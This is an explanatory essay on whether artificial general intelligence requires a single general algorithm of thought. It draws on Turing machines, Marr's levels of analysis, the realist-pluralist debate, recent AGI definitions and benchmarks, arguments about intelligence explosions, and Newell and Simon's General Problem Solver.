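# Does artificial general intelligence presuppose a single algorithm of thought?

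## What does it mean to say that intelligence is an algorithm?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system with broad problem-solving ability, usually at or above the human level, unlike a program that only plays chess. People disagree about how to define it and whether the idea makes sense. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the cognitive neuroscientist Gary Lupyan says that people in AI research tend to be too sure of themselves about intelligence and about how to test a machine for it. Other critics think that anyone who expects AGI must believe, perhaps without noticing, in the single-algorithm thesis, which holds that there is a single abstract procedure of general problem-solving that brains carry out more or less well and that a program could also carry out, quickly and reliably.

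Whether AGI presupposes a single algorithm of thought depends partly on what "algorithm" means. People sometimes use the word for the problem a system solves and sometimes for the steps it takes to solve it, and much of the disagreement comes from that difference.

### Algorithms and the machines that run them

An algorithm is a finite, exact procedure for turning inputs into outputs, such as the column addition children learn at school. Tamburrini (1998), in *Turing machines*, characterises such a procedure as mechanical, stepwise and deterministic, so whoever follows it needs no insight and only has to apply the next rule. A program is an algorithm written in a notation that some machine can execute.

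The exact theory of algorithms began with Alan Turing in 1936. He wanted to prove that no mechanical method can decide, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is derivable, and a proof about all possible methods required a definition of "method". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes the imaginary device he used to define it, which has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. The device's program is a finite table of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state and symbol, which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next.

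The device can add two numbers using only four states and a table of rules that doesn't refer to numbers. A row of n + 1 strokes represents the number n, so 3 is four strokes and 4 is five. To add them, the machine starts with the two rows separated by one blank square. It erases the first stroke, moves right to the blank, fills it with a stroke, returns to the left end and erases one more stroke. This leaves an unbroken row of eight strokes, which represents 7.

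Turing then designed a universal machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine. Its tape holds the other machine's rules, written in a code of letters (state number three becomes DAAA), and a series of snapshots of what that machine would be doing. In each cycle, the universal machine looks at the latest snapshot, finds the rule that fits, and writes the next snapshot. Since the imitated machine's rules are just text on the tape, anyone can replace them with others. An ordinary computer works on the same principle, which is why one laptop can run both a word processor and a chess program. Most computer scientists also accept the Church-Turing thesis, according to which anything computable can be computed by some Turing machine. So if general problem-solving is an algorithm, a computer can in principle run it.

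That conclusion is weaker than it looks. A universal machine will run whatever program someone puts on its tape, but it has no way to find the program needed to solve a new problem, so it is not itself a general problem-solver. The Church-Turing thesis concerns which functions a machine can compute, not how it computes them. Turing also deliberately gave his machines unlimited tape and time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some functions that are computable in his sense might need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

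### The problem, the procedure and the hardware

The most important distinction for this subject comes from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. Marr (1982) used a supermarket cash register as an example and explained it at three levels.

The top level is the problem: what the cash register does, and why. It adds prices rather than multiplying them because shoppers expect certain things of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not depend on the order of the goods or on whether they are split into two piles, and a refund should cancel a purchase. Marr observed that these conditions uniquely define addition. The middle level is the procedure, which consists of a way of representing numbers, such as Arabic numerals, and an algorithm for working on them, such as the rule of carrying. The bottom level is the hardware. A child adding on paper and the transistors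 in the register may follow the same algorithm in different materials. Marr also gave the example of a tic-tac-toe computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built out of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set for children. It runs the standard unbeatable algorithm for the game.

Marr and Poggio described four levels in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, while Marr's book has three, so the number isn't fixed. More importantly, the levels constrain each other only loosely, because many procedures can solve the same problem and many kinds of hardware can run the same procedure.

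Different algorithms can do the same task, such as putting the numbers 4, 1, 3, 2 in order. Bubble sort runs along the list comparing neighbours and swaps any pair that is out of order. The list reads 1, 3, 2, 4 after the first pass and 1, 2, 3, 4 after the second, and the third pass makes no swaps. The passes take three, two and one comparisons, or six in all. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half (giving 1, 4 and 2, 3), and then merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. It takes five comparisons in all.

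The difference between six comparisons and five is small, but the gap widens as the list grows. For n items, plain bubble sort makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, while merge sort makes roughly n log₂ n. For a million items, that is about 5 × 10¹¹ comparisons for bubble sort and 2 × 10⁷ for merge sort. A machine that makes a billion comparisons a second would take more than eight minutes with bubble sort and about a fiftieth of a second with merge sort. Yet the two programs compute the same function. They return the same output for every list, so someone who saw only the inputs and outputs could not tell them apart.

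So two systems can have the same ability without using the same algorithm. People readily accept this about sorting, but when two systems can both plan or both prove theorems, they often infer that the systems share some internal process. They may be right. Marr thought that evidence could settle such questions, since different algorithms tend to fail in different ways when they are pushed to their limits or deprived of information. For example, he and Tomaso Poggio devised two successive algorithms for stereo vision, the recovery of depth from the two eyes' images. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain does not use the first, and supplied the best evidence that it uses something like the second.

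### Why critics reach for Plato

Critics of the single-algorithm thesis sometimes call it Platonic. In Plato's dialogues, a Form is the one thing that many particular things have in common. A bowling ball, a basketball and a circle on a blackboard are all round, and Roundness is the Form they share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Middle Period Metaphysics and Epistemology* explains that Forms exist outside space and time, and that particular things strive to be like them but fall short. (Plato never describes the Forms in detail; the "theory" is a reconstruction by scholars.) His example in the *Phaedo* is a pair of equal sticks, which are never quite what equality itself is. Scholars still disagree about what this shortfall amounts to, according to *The Shortfall of Sticks and Stones*. In the case of AGI, the Form would be one perfect pattern of intelligence that exists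 nowhere in particular, with human brains as poor copies and future machines as better ones.

The label "Platonic" fits the single-algorithm thesis only in part. The thesis looks Platonic because it treats very different systems as approximations to one ideal and ranks them by their distance from it. But its claim that intelligence is an abstract algorithm does not make it Platonic. Merge sort is abstract too, yet a programmer can use it without any opinion about a realm outside space and time, and a computer can run it exactly.

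### Realists and pluralists

*Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) calls the idea that intelligence is an algorithm "realist" and contrasts it with pluralism. Realists, as the paper describes them, hold that a single, universal computational process constitutes intelligence in every system that has it, that science can discover this process, and that we can meaningfully rank dolphins, humans and AIs by how well they approximate it. The paper's leading example of realist thinking is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent.

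Intelligence pluralists deny all three. They hold that intelligence consists of many processes with no common measure, that each process makes sense only within the setting in which it evolved or developed, and that comparing the "intelligence" of different systems is impossible or meaningless.

Oldenburg and colleagues infer these views from how researchers design tests and interpret results, not from a survey. They present the two positions as ends of a spectrum. Few people may hold either position in full. For example, a researcher may believe in one universal process but still test each ability separately because no universal test is feasible yet.

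The desert ant is the clearest example of the argument. It forages across almost featureless ground and finds its way home by path integration, tracking the distance and direction it has travelled and computing the way back. This method would do very badly in a forest, which is full of obstacles and landmarks, and where an animal does better to steer by the landmarks. Each method is optimal in its own environment. Pluralists conclude that the realist faces a dilemma. Either there is no universal optimum, or the optimum depends on context and is therefore not universal.

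Realists answer that the pluralist has confused two kinds of diversity. Ants and humans navigate differently, but both solve, approximately, one abstract problem: planning the best path under uncertainty. Pluralists reply that "path planning" is a description that human analysts impose afterwards. The ant is not solving that problem, or any problem that exists apart from ants and deserts. (At this point the authors have the ants following chemical gradients, which does not match their own account of path integration, but nothing in the argument hangs on it.)

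Both sides overreach. In Marr's terms, the realist answers that intelligent systems solve the same problem, though their procedures may differ as much as bubble sort and merge sort. That may be enough for comparing an ant with a human, but it doesn't show that they run the same algorithm. Oldenburg and colleagues make the same shift in their definition of realism, which begins with a single process and later becomes the claim that all intelligent behaviour optimises the same abstract objective, such as expected utility within computational limits. Many different procedures could optimise the same objective.

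The pluralist's dilemma also has a gap, because a rule can take context as an input. For example, a navigation rule could prescribe path integration on bare ground and landmarks in a wood. Such a rule is universal even though the behaviour it recommends varies. This leaves open whether any single rule could cover all of intelligence, and whether it would be more than a long list of special cases.

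Research on eye movements provides some evidence that different creatures can face the same problem. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, stress that Marr's top level includes the question of why a system computes one function and not another, and that the answer lies in the system's environment. Their example is a brain circuit that turns signals for the eye's velocity into signals for its position. The circuit performs integration, because position is the integral of velocity. This favours the pluralist in one respect, since nobody could identify the function without looking at what the circuit is for. But researchers attribute the same function to circuits in cats, monkeys and goldfish, so a problem that depends on context can still recur across species. Eye control is, however, very different from general intelligence.

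Pluralism also has a drawback, which Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If every strategy that lets a creature thrive in its niche counts as intelligent, then nearly everything alive is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists ask about other properties instead, such as how dangerous one agent is to others.

### Five claims instead of one

Realism and pluralism each combine several claims, and it is easy to mistake an argument against one claim for an argument against the rest. This report therefore divides the single-algorithm thesis further, using its own scheme rather than a standard one.

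| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| Existence | One can describe general problem-solving without reference to neurons, chips or any other substrate. |
| Unity | General problem-solving is one procedure and not a collection of them. |
| Compactness | The procedure is short. |
| Portability | A program can carry it out. |
| Speed with reliability | The program can run fast and make few errors. |

A thoroughgoing pluralist rejects the existence claim. The octopus does a significant part of its neural processing in its arms, and pluralists hold that its intelligence belongs to its body, nerves and the sea together, so that an algorithm of intelligence can't be extracted from it any more than an algorithm of wetness can be extracted from water. The same pluralist can accept much of what engineers do. Oldenburg and colleagues note that pluralists have no objection to mathematical models of ant navigation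 or human planning, and that some cognitive scientists model the mind one ability at a time, studying logical reasoning separately from how people lie. A program might then reproduce each ability. The pluralist denies only that there is something further, general problem-solving, to describe. The existence claim is closely related to functionalism, the view that mental states depend on their roles and not on their material.

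The claim that intelligence is a single algorithm is trivially true in one sense, because any two programs become one if a programmer adds a line at the top that chooses between them. Even a thousand unrelated tricks combined this way would count as "one algorithm". For the claim to have content, the same steps must perform most of the computation on very different problems.

In *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, the AGI researchers Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson deny that problem-solving follows a fixed algorithm, though they expect computers to be able to reproduce many or most mental processes. They want a theory of intelligence that is independent of its medium, with human and computer intelligence as special cases. On their view, a mind links many small steps together as it goes. Each step follows an algorithm, but the choice of the next step depends on the situation and on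 everything the system has learned, so the system may treat the same problem differently the second time. A defender of a single algorithm can object that in a computer some program must still choose the steps, and that a program which takes the system's whole history as input is an algorithm in Turing's sense. Wang and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that one may stretch the word that far, but then every solution has its own one-time algorithm, and the traditional theory of computation is of little use for understanding it.

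One can expect AGI without believing that intelligence is a single algorithm. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (4gravitons, 2025) compares AGI to the word processor, which changed the secretary's job without doing everything a secretary did in the 1960s. AGI would likewise do a range of intellectual tasks well enough that people use it instead of hiring someone. This doesn't require general intelligence to be a scientific quantity.

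Whether intelligence is compact is a separate question from whether it is a single algorithm. Someone could hold that the brain applies one procedure to every problem, but that a full description of the procedure would be very long because it includes millions of details about the world acquired through evolution and experience. The AI researcher Richard Ngo asks whether intelligence is more like momentum, which has a one-line formula, or evolutionary fitness, which depends on a great many details of the organism and its habitat.

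Portability follows from the others only if the abstract description is an algorithm. A universal machine can run any algorithm, but an exact description need not be one. The standard example is AIXI, an ideal agent with a short, precise definition that no program can compute. So a person could regard AIXI as the correct account of general intelligence, and thereby accept existence, unity and compactness, but still deny that any machine will ever carry it out.

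Turing's theory leaves only the claim about speed and reliability completely open. The Tinkertoy computer carries out its algorithm, but Marr called it a "monstrously ungainly engine", and tic-tac-toe is a very small problem. Marr also explained why a procedure that suits a brain might suit a chip badly. The digital computers of his day had about as many connections as logic gates, whereas a brain has about ten thousand connections for every nerve cell, because biological wiring is easy to add and grows in three dimensions. The brain is therefore well suited to doing many things at once, while the computers Marr knew often did better working in series. Speed and reliability can also conflict, since the more efficient of two algorithms is sometimes more sensitive to small errors in its data. So a person could accept the first four claims and still expect a machine running the algorithm of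 thought to be slower than a human being, or worse at coping with bad information.

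## Do definitions of AGI require such an algorithm?

If AGI presupposes a single algorithm of thought, that assumption should appear in its definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold, and attributes much of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive to people defining it differently. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do the work in any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Although complexity and speed are properties of the machinery, Gubrud did not specify a procedure it must follow.

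### Definitions by performance

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It is unclear what "most" means or which tasks count, but those are questions about output. "Autonomous" describes behaviour, since it means that nobody has to direct each step, so a system could meet the definition using any mechanism. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive restated the company's mission but gave no new definition (Altman, 2026).

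*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten abilities, including general knowledge, working memory, visual processing and speed, each scored out of 10. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for long-term memory storage, because it had no appreciable ability to retain new information between conversations.

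This definition comes closer to specifying a mechanism than OpenAI's does. Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a system has each ability or only compensates for lacking it, and they call the workarounds "capability contortions". For example, a model without lasting memory can reread a very long prompt each time, but this fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. The mechanism they look for has many parts, however. They describe human cognition as "not a monolithic capability", suggest that the missing memory might take the form of a separate module, and compare overall intelligence to an engine's horsepower, which any one defective part can limit. If anything, their definition gives a reason to doubt that general problem-solving is one procedure.

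Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare AI systems with a sample of adults on ten faculties. They measure what a system accomplishes rather than how, a distinction for which they cite Marr, so they don't have to assume any particular mechanism. An earlier DeepMind framework, Levels of AGI, made the same choice. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) reports that the framework chose capabilities over processes because researchers have little insight into how many AI systems work, and that this choice might be reconsidered if that changes. It also mentions another possible reason, which is that a definition should not settle in advance the empirical question of whether human-like results need human-like processes. That seems to me the better reason to build on. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't think the choice is neutral, though, since it affects which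 kinds of AI attract money.

### The comparison with chimpanzees

Some writers on AI risk define general intelligence as whatever lets humans learn so many more subjects than chimpanzees can. Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but humans have engineered skyscrapers and worked out relativity without an instinct for either. Chimpanzees, whose brains are about a third the size of human brains, have done nothing comparable. On this definition, an AGI would have the same property as humans, but it could learn a great many new fields and still be worse than a person at most of them.

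The definition describes a phenomenon without explaining it, but it does suggest part of an explanation. Humans are better than chimpanzees at both proving theorems and landing probes on Mars, and evolution selected for neither skill. The two skills therefore probably share some mental work. This is evidence for a common core of intelligence, although that core might consist of several new algorithms, improvements to old ones and a bigger brain.

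### Ten thousand specialists and a dispatcher

Suppose a company builds 10,000 programs, each of which does one job better than a human professional. One translates Portuguese contracts, another reads chest X-rays, and another plays bridge. The programs share no code. A separate dispatcher program reads each request and passes it to the right specialist.

If the 10,000 jobs make up most economically valuable work and the bundle runs without supervision, it is AGI by OpenAI's definition. Burnell and colleagues would also test it as a single system, because they think evaluators should include a system's built-in tools and modules. They point out that the human brain has specialised modules too. They admit the awkward consequence that the same model counts as more intelligent when it has better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. According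 to Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, the philosopher Nick Bostrom denies that human-level machine intelligence needs general ability at all. The bundle is also a lot like a firm, and he counts firms among the collectives that increase intelligence.

If it seems absurd to call this bundle generally intelligent, the most plausible reason is that it can't do the 10,001st job. When a customer asks for something that nobody foresaw, the dispatcher has nowhere to send the request. The bundle therefore fails by the comparison with chimpanzees, since it is like a bee with 10,000 instincts. It also fails the definition in Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin's edited book, which popularized the term AGI. That definition includes learning to solve problems that the system didn't know about when it was created. The bundle would also struggle with the tests above, because Burnell and colleagues list learning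 among their ten faculties and Hendrycks and colleagues include problems that old habits can't solve.

The company could add a specialist in learning that writes a new program whenever an unfamiliar job arrives. The dispatcher would also have to improve. Moving an elderly parent to another country, for example, requires legal, medical and financial help, and the answers have to fit together. A dispatcher that could break up any such request and reconcile the results would be doing a large part of general problem-solving itself. So the more demanding definitions require some machinery that is useful for many kinds of problem. But that machinery could include several learning methods for different kinds of job, and its full description could be enormous.

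### Why a finite system must compute

The best reason to think a capable system must contain procedures of some kind is a simple counting argument. It starts from the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) asks what the rulebook must contain if the questions include arithmetic.

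It could contain a table of every multiplication problem with its answer. There are about 10¹⁰ ten-digit numbers, so a table with the product of every pair has about 10²⁰ entries. At eight or nine bytes per product, it would fill tens of millions of 20-terabyte hard drives. For forty-digit numbers, the table needs about 10⁸⁰ entries, roughly one for every atom in the observable universe. No finite table could cover numbers of every length.

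The multiplication method that children learn at school works for numbers of any length. Choi estimates that it takes about 800 bits to write down, with 700 for the table of single-digit products and 100 for the rules about carrying and splitting numbers into digits. Multiplying longer numbers takes more paper but requires no additional rules. A finite system that can multiply numbers of any length must compute the answers, because it can't store them all. Choi generalizes this into a criterion under which a system "knows" a domain if its description stays the same length while the number of independent answers it can produce grows without limit.

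The argument works for arithmetic. Nobody can multiply numbers of any length, but forty digits are enough to make a table of answers impossibly large. Choi extends the argument to every open-ended part of a conversation, arguing that there are also infinitely many questions about history or geography. This step is weaker, because one stock reply can serve for many questions, and people often don't know the answer. Still, a table with one reply for each possible 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words would have 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, so neither brains nor computers can be conversing that way.

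None of this shows that there is only one procedure. The argument applies to each domain separately, so a rulebook with unrelated chapters on multiplication, chess and grammar would satisfy it. Even for multiplication, the argument doesn't single out one procedure. Choi describes a man who can only add. He works out 3 × 4 by adding 3 four times, keeping count on a scratchpad, and he gets the same products as someone who uses the school method.

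A defender of the single-algorithm thesis might apply the same argument to kinds of problem. There are endlessly many kinds, and a finite system can't store a separate procedure for each, so a system that solved them all would need some way to produce new procedures. This argument is more promising, but no human can solve endlessly many kinds of problem, and none of the definitions above requires an AGI to. A system could also have several ways of producing procedures, just as it could have several ways of multiplying.

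### Is superintelligence like a superpower?

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks it is a mistake to treat intelligence as one thing that a machine could have more of. *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, contains Pinker's case and Aaronson's replies. Their debate began with GPT-3 and DALL-E, early systems for generating text and images.

Pinker accepts that a general factor summarises differences in people's test scores, but he considers it irrelevant to AI. He compares it to a magazine's overall rating of cars. A car with a powerful engine may well have a good sound system too, but that correlation doesn't explain how engines work, and extrapolating the rating to a "supervehicle" is fantasy. He argues that if very high IQ test scores were enough for superintelligence, it would have arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could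 already recall strings of digits far better than any human. He likens "superintelligence" to "superpower". Anyone can imagine a being with flight, X-ray vision and enormous strength, and engineers have built machines that do each of these things, but no single physiology provides them all. Pinker would rather study particular mechanisms, such as search and pattern-matching, than combine them into one variable.

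Aaronson replies that Pinker confuses whether a concept is coherent with whether anything physical could fit it. He calls a concept coherent if people could recognise an example when they saw one. By that test a perpetual motion machine is coherent, though presumably impossible. So is a superintelligence, which would surpass the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding by as much as he surpassed an average person. Aaronson also argues that superintelligence may be physically possible. The width of the birth canal and the body's energy supply limited the size of the human brain, and natural selection did not favour skill at algebraic number theory, so he sees no reason to think that humans are near the physical limit of intelligence.

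Pinker then clarified that by "incoherent" he meant that the word corresponds to no single phenomenon in the world. He added that even one task, such as driving, can be very hard, and that a machine that does everything might be possible but not worth the trouble, like the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners predicted in the 1960s. In response, Aaronson imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations, and who asks why anyone would combine such different abilities. The sceptic would have been right that each was difficult, but wrong to conclude that the device made no sense.

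The computer is a good answer to the superpower analogy, since it shows that very different abilities can have a common basis. But it doesn't help the single-algorithm thesis much, because programmers had to write the calendar and the music player separately, just like the 10,000 specialists. Aaronson doesn't need anything stronger, because his worry about devices that do everything important better than people can is about performance. Pinker's objection is more of a problem for someone who treats intelligence as a single quantity and draws conclusions from its growth.

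### Intelligence as a bundle of correlations

People who expect an "intelligence explosion" seem to reason this way. They think AI might become good enough at improving AI that each improvement speeds up the next. Critics have called this Platonism. The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) that an explosion only requires intelligence to exist in the fuzzy way that ordinary concepts do.

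Alexander thinks that concepts are bundles of useful correlations, and his example is strength. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is shorthand for a long list of claims, such as that he would beat her at boxing, wrestling and lifting weights. The shorthand works because these abilities tend to go together. But if Tyson could outbox Arnold Schwarzenegger while Schwarzenegger could lift more, there would be no fact about which of them was stronger. And if arm strength turned out to have nothing to do with grip strength or with winning fights, people would do well to drop the concept.

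Alexander argues that intelligence passes the same test. Verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, the American college admission test, correlate at 0.72, while the grip strengths of a person's two hands correlate at 0.76. Some people write brilliantly but can't do mathematics, which is consistent with a correlation below 1. The chess champion Garry Kasparov scored 135 on an IQ test, which Alexander thinks could be seen as surprisingly low for the best chess player in the world or surprisingly high for someone selected only for chess. The pattern extends beyond humans, since people do better than chimpanzees on both halves of the SAT, and GPT-4 does better than GPT-2.

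Alexander also argues from the history of AI. For years, he says, fashionable researchers mocked the idea of "intelligence" as a magic substance, likening it to trying to build a car by cramming horsepower under the bonnet. OpenAI then trained a very large network on a lot of data, without building in linguists' insights, and got a system that used language almost perfectly. Alexander connects this with the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that clever attempts to program understanding by hand work less well than adding computing power and data.

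Alexander argues that an intelligence explosion needs nothing mystical. He imagines steroids in a box with a lid so tight that only a strong person can open it, and whoever does becomes stronger still. We can understand this "strength explosion" without a Platonic Form of Strength. He says humans have already had modest intelligence explosions, when they invented writing and when they began adding iodine to their diet. An AI that was better than humans at designing chips could likewise help to build bigger AIs.

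This successfully answers the charge of Platonism, because someone can talk about more and less intelligent systems, and about feedback between them, without believing in one perfect pattern. Alexander says he has only shown that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, not that one will happen. The steroid example needs even less than he claims, because it only requires the strength to open one lid. An AI that was superb at AI research and mediocre at everything else could start the same kind of feedback. How far it would go depends on how much each improvement helped with the next, and we can't learn that from correlations between test scores.

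The correlations also don't show what causes them. A correlation of 0.72 means that scores on one half of the SAT statistically account for about half of the variation in the other (0.72² ≈ 0.52). A shared mental procedure could explain that, but so could good schools, good nutrition and less exposure to lead, all of which Alexander lists among the causes. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe the same weakness in the statistical methods behind the general factor, because causal structures other than a common cause could also produce the pattern.

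It is also unclear how far correlations among humans carry over to machines. Hendrycks and colleagues' scores support both sides. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, seven of the ten abilities improved, three stayed the same and none declined, which is roughly what Alexander would predict. But GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a more uneven profile than one would expect in a healthy adult. Two models from one company are very little evidence, and OpenAI set out to make the later one better at many things.

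Alexander explains the success of large networks by saying that animal intelligence, including human intelligence, is "a blob of neural network" arranged to learn whatever it wants efficiently. This is a claim about mechanism, not just correlations, and it comes much closer to the single-algorithm thesis than the rest of his reply, but his defence of the intelligence explosion doesn't depend on it.

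### Has general intelligence already arrived?

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models already have general intelligence. They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks a human can do, and require both breadth across many fields and depth within them. They would judge machines as people judge each other, from behaviour and conversation, without examining their internal workings.

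Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, describes Chen and colleagues' three tiers of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next is expert performance in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models have reached the lower two. The commentary's opening lines mention gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a Turing test from March 2025 in which people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they did actual humans.

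Other definitions lead to different conclusions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the standard of a well-educated adult requires parity across the whole range of abilities, so the systems that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2025 do not meet it. Chen and colleagues also say that intelligence doesn't require autonomy, since the Oracle of Delphi answered only when asked. OpenAI's charter, however, requires "highly autonomous" systems. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the commentary moves from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though they were the same.

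Several philosophers raised further objections in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a summary of the commentary. Daniel Story pointed out that the commentary defines AGI by what humans can do, but dismisses the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. Will Conner suggested that general intelligence might require a system to form new goals in new situations and pursue them, and thought that the commentary's example of the Oracle did little to answer this.

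Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, says that the commentary rests on functionalism, which he describes as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. He considers it circular to test language models by whether their language is convincing, because engineers optimised them to produce convincing language. In his view, an LLM that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but saying that it knows the law requires a further inference. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, likewise denies that success on benchmarks entails general intelligence.

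The charge of circularity is strongest for conversation and weaker for tasks whose results can be checked independently. Salvaggio accepts, for example, that code either runs or doesn't. He labels the view that the right behaviour is enough for intelligence "functionalism", but it is closer to behaviourism. Functionalists care about the roles that inner states play, so they can deny that a giant table of stored replies is intelligent, however good those replies are.

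The philosopher Tim Maudlin uses that table against Chen and colleagues. He argues that behaviour can't define intelligence, because the table could in principle handle any typed conversation, yet nobody would call it intelligent. When people credit each other with intelligence, he argues, they assume that others produce their answers in much the same way as they do, and they have no such assurance about a computer. Choi's arithmetic shows that such a table could never exist, but Maudlin thinks its size doesn't matter, because his argument is about what the word "intelligence" means. He is right that behaviour is only evidence of intelligence. But since the table is physically impossible, good answers to a wide range of unforeseen questions are fairly strong evidence that a system is using some procedure. Maudlin also says that language models prove an unintelligent system can give good answers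 without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

Maudlin's requirement makes mechanism part of the definition. If intelligence means producing answers in ways appropriately similar to those of humans, then a machine with AGI must share something of the human process. Maudlin, a sceptic about machine intelligence, therefore comes closer to requiring a common procedure than OpenAI or Chen and colleagues do. But he doesn't say that the human way is a single algorithm, and he stresses that nobody yet understands how people produce their answers.

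Kenny Easwaran, another philosopher in the same discussion, suspects that people who talk of general intelligence illegitimately mix whatever humans have with Turing's idea of a universal machine. The best attempt at a universal measure of intelligence that he knows of, a 2007 formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, depends on how one weights the possible problems. Easwaran accepts that humans are more general than thermostats or bacteria. But he thinks humans have a different range of abilities from some animals, corporations or neural networks, and doubts that either side is "more general" than the other.

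## What happened when researchers tried to program a general problem-solver?

In 1957 Allen Newell, the programmer Cliff Shaw and the political scientist Herbert Simon tried to write a program that could solve problems in general. Philosophers still dispute whether such a program is possible. In 1956 the three had finished the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. For the new program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), they separated the method of solving problems from the facts about logic. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) described it in thirty pages.

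The General Problem Solver (GPS) was meant to do less than its name implies. The University of Texas at Austin describes it as an attempt to build a mechanism that could solve problems in a new area if given knowledge specific to that area. Although the method was general, someone had to supply the knowledge for each one.

### Means-ends analysis

The method is called means-ends analysis, and Newell and Simon illustrated it with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference between what the parent has and what the parent wants is distance. A car would reduce the distance, but the parent's car won't start because it needs a new battery. Garages have batteries, so the parent now has the smaller problem of contacting a garage.

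To give GPS a problem, a programmer described the starting state, the goal and the operators, which are actions that turn one state into another. The programmer also listed the ways in which two states could differ, ranked those differences by importance, and specified which operators reduced which differences. GPS then repeated a short cycle:

1. Compare the current state with the goal, and stop if they match.
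2. Pick the most important difference between them.
3. Choose an operator that reduces that difference.
4. Apply the operator if its conditions hold. If they don't, make it a subgoal to bring them about, and run the same cycle on the subgoal.

The Tower of Hanoi shows how this works. The puzzle has three pegs, A, B and C, and a stack of discs on peg A with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to peg C, one disc at a time, without putting a disc on top of a smaller one. Suppose there are three discs, and the programmer ranks a misplaced large disc as the most important difference, followed by the medium disc and then the small one.

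The large disc should be on C, so the program chooses the operator that moves it there. The other two discs are in the way, so it sets a subgoal of getting them to B. For that subgoal the most important difference is the position of the medium disc, but the small disc is on top of it, so the program sets a further subgoal of moving the small disc to C. Nothing prevents that, so the program makes its first move. It then moves the medium disc to B, puts the small disc on top of it, and moves the large disc to C. The program compares the state with the goal again. The medium disc should be on C but is underneath the small one, so the small disc goes to A, the medium disc to C, and the small disc to C. That makes seven moves, the fewest possible. There are more than a thousand legal sequences of seven moves, and this is the only one that solves the puzzle.

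The program's success here depends heavily on the programmer's ranking. If the ranking put the small disc first and the large disc last, the program would begin by building a tower of two discs on C, where the large disc has to go, and would then have to take it apart.

Newell and Simon also meant means-ends analysis as a theory of how people think. Anderson (1993), in *Problem Solving and Learning*, accepted it as a general description of the structure of human cognition, but thought it needed an account of learning. People improve with practice, whereas GPS would solve the Tower of Hanoi the same way the hundredth time as the first. His own theory, ACT*, consists of "production rules", each of which pairs a condition with an action and has a strength that practice can increase.

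### Eleven kinds of task

*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) documents an early version of GPS that had only two kinds of problem to work on. George Ernst then worked with Newell to extend the range, and their book *GPS* (1969), which grew out of a 1966 thesis, covers eleven. These included the Tower of Hanoi, measuring out water with jugs, getting missionaries and cannibals safely across a river, simple integrals, parsing a sentence, continuing a series of letters, and proving a theorem in logic.

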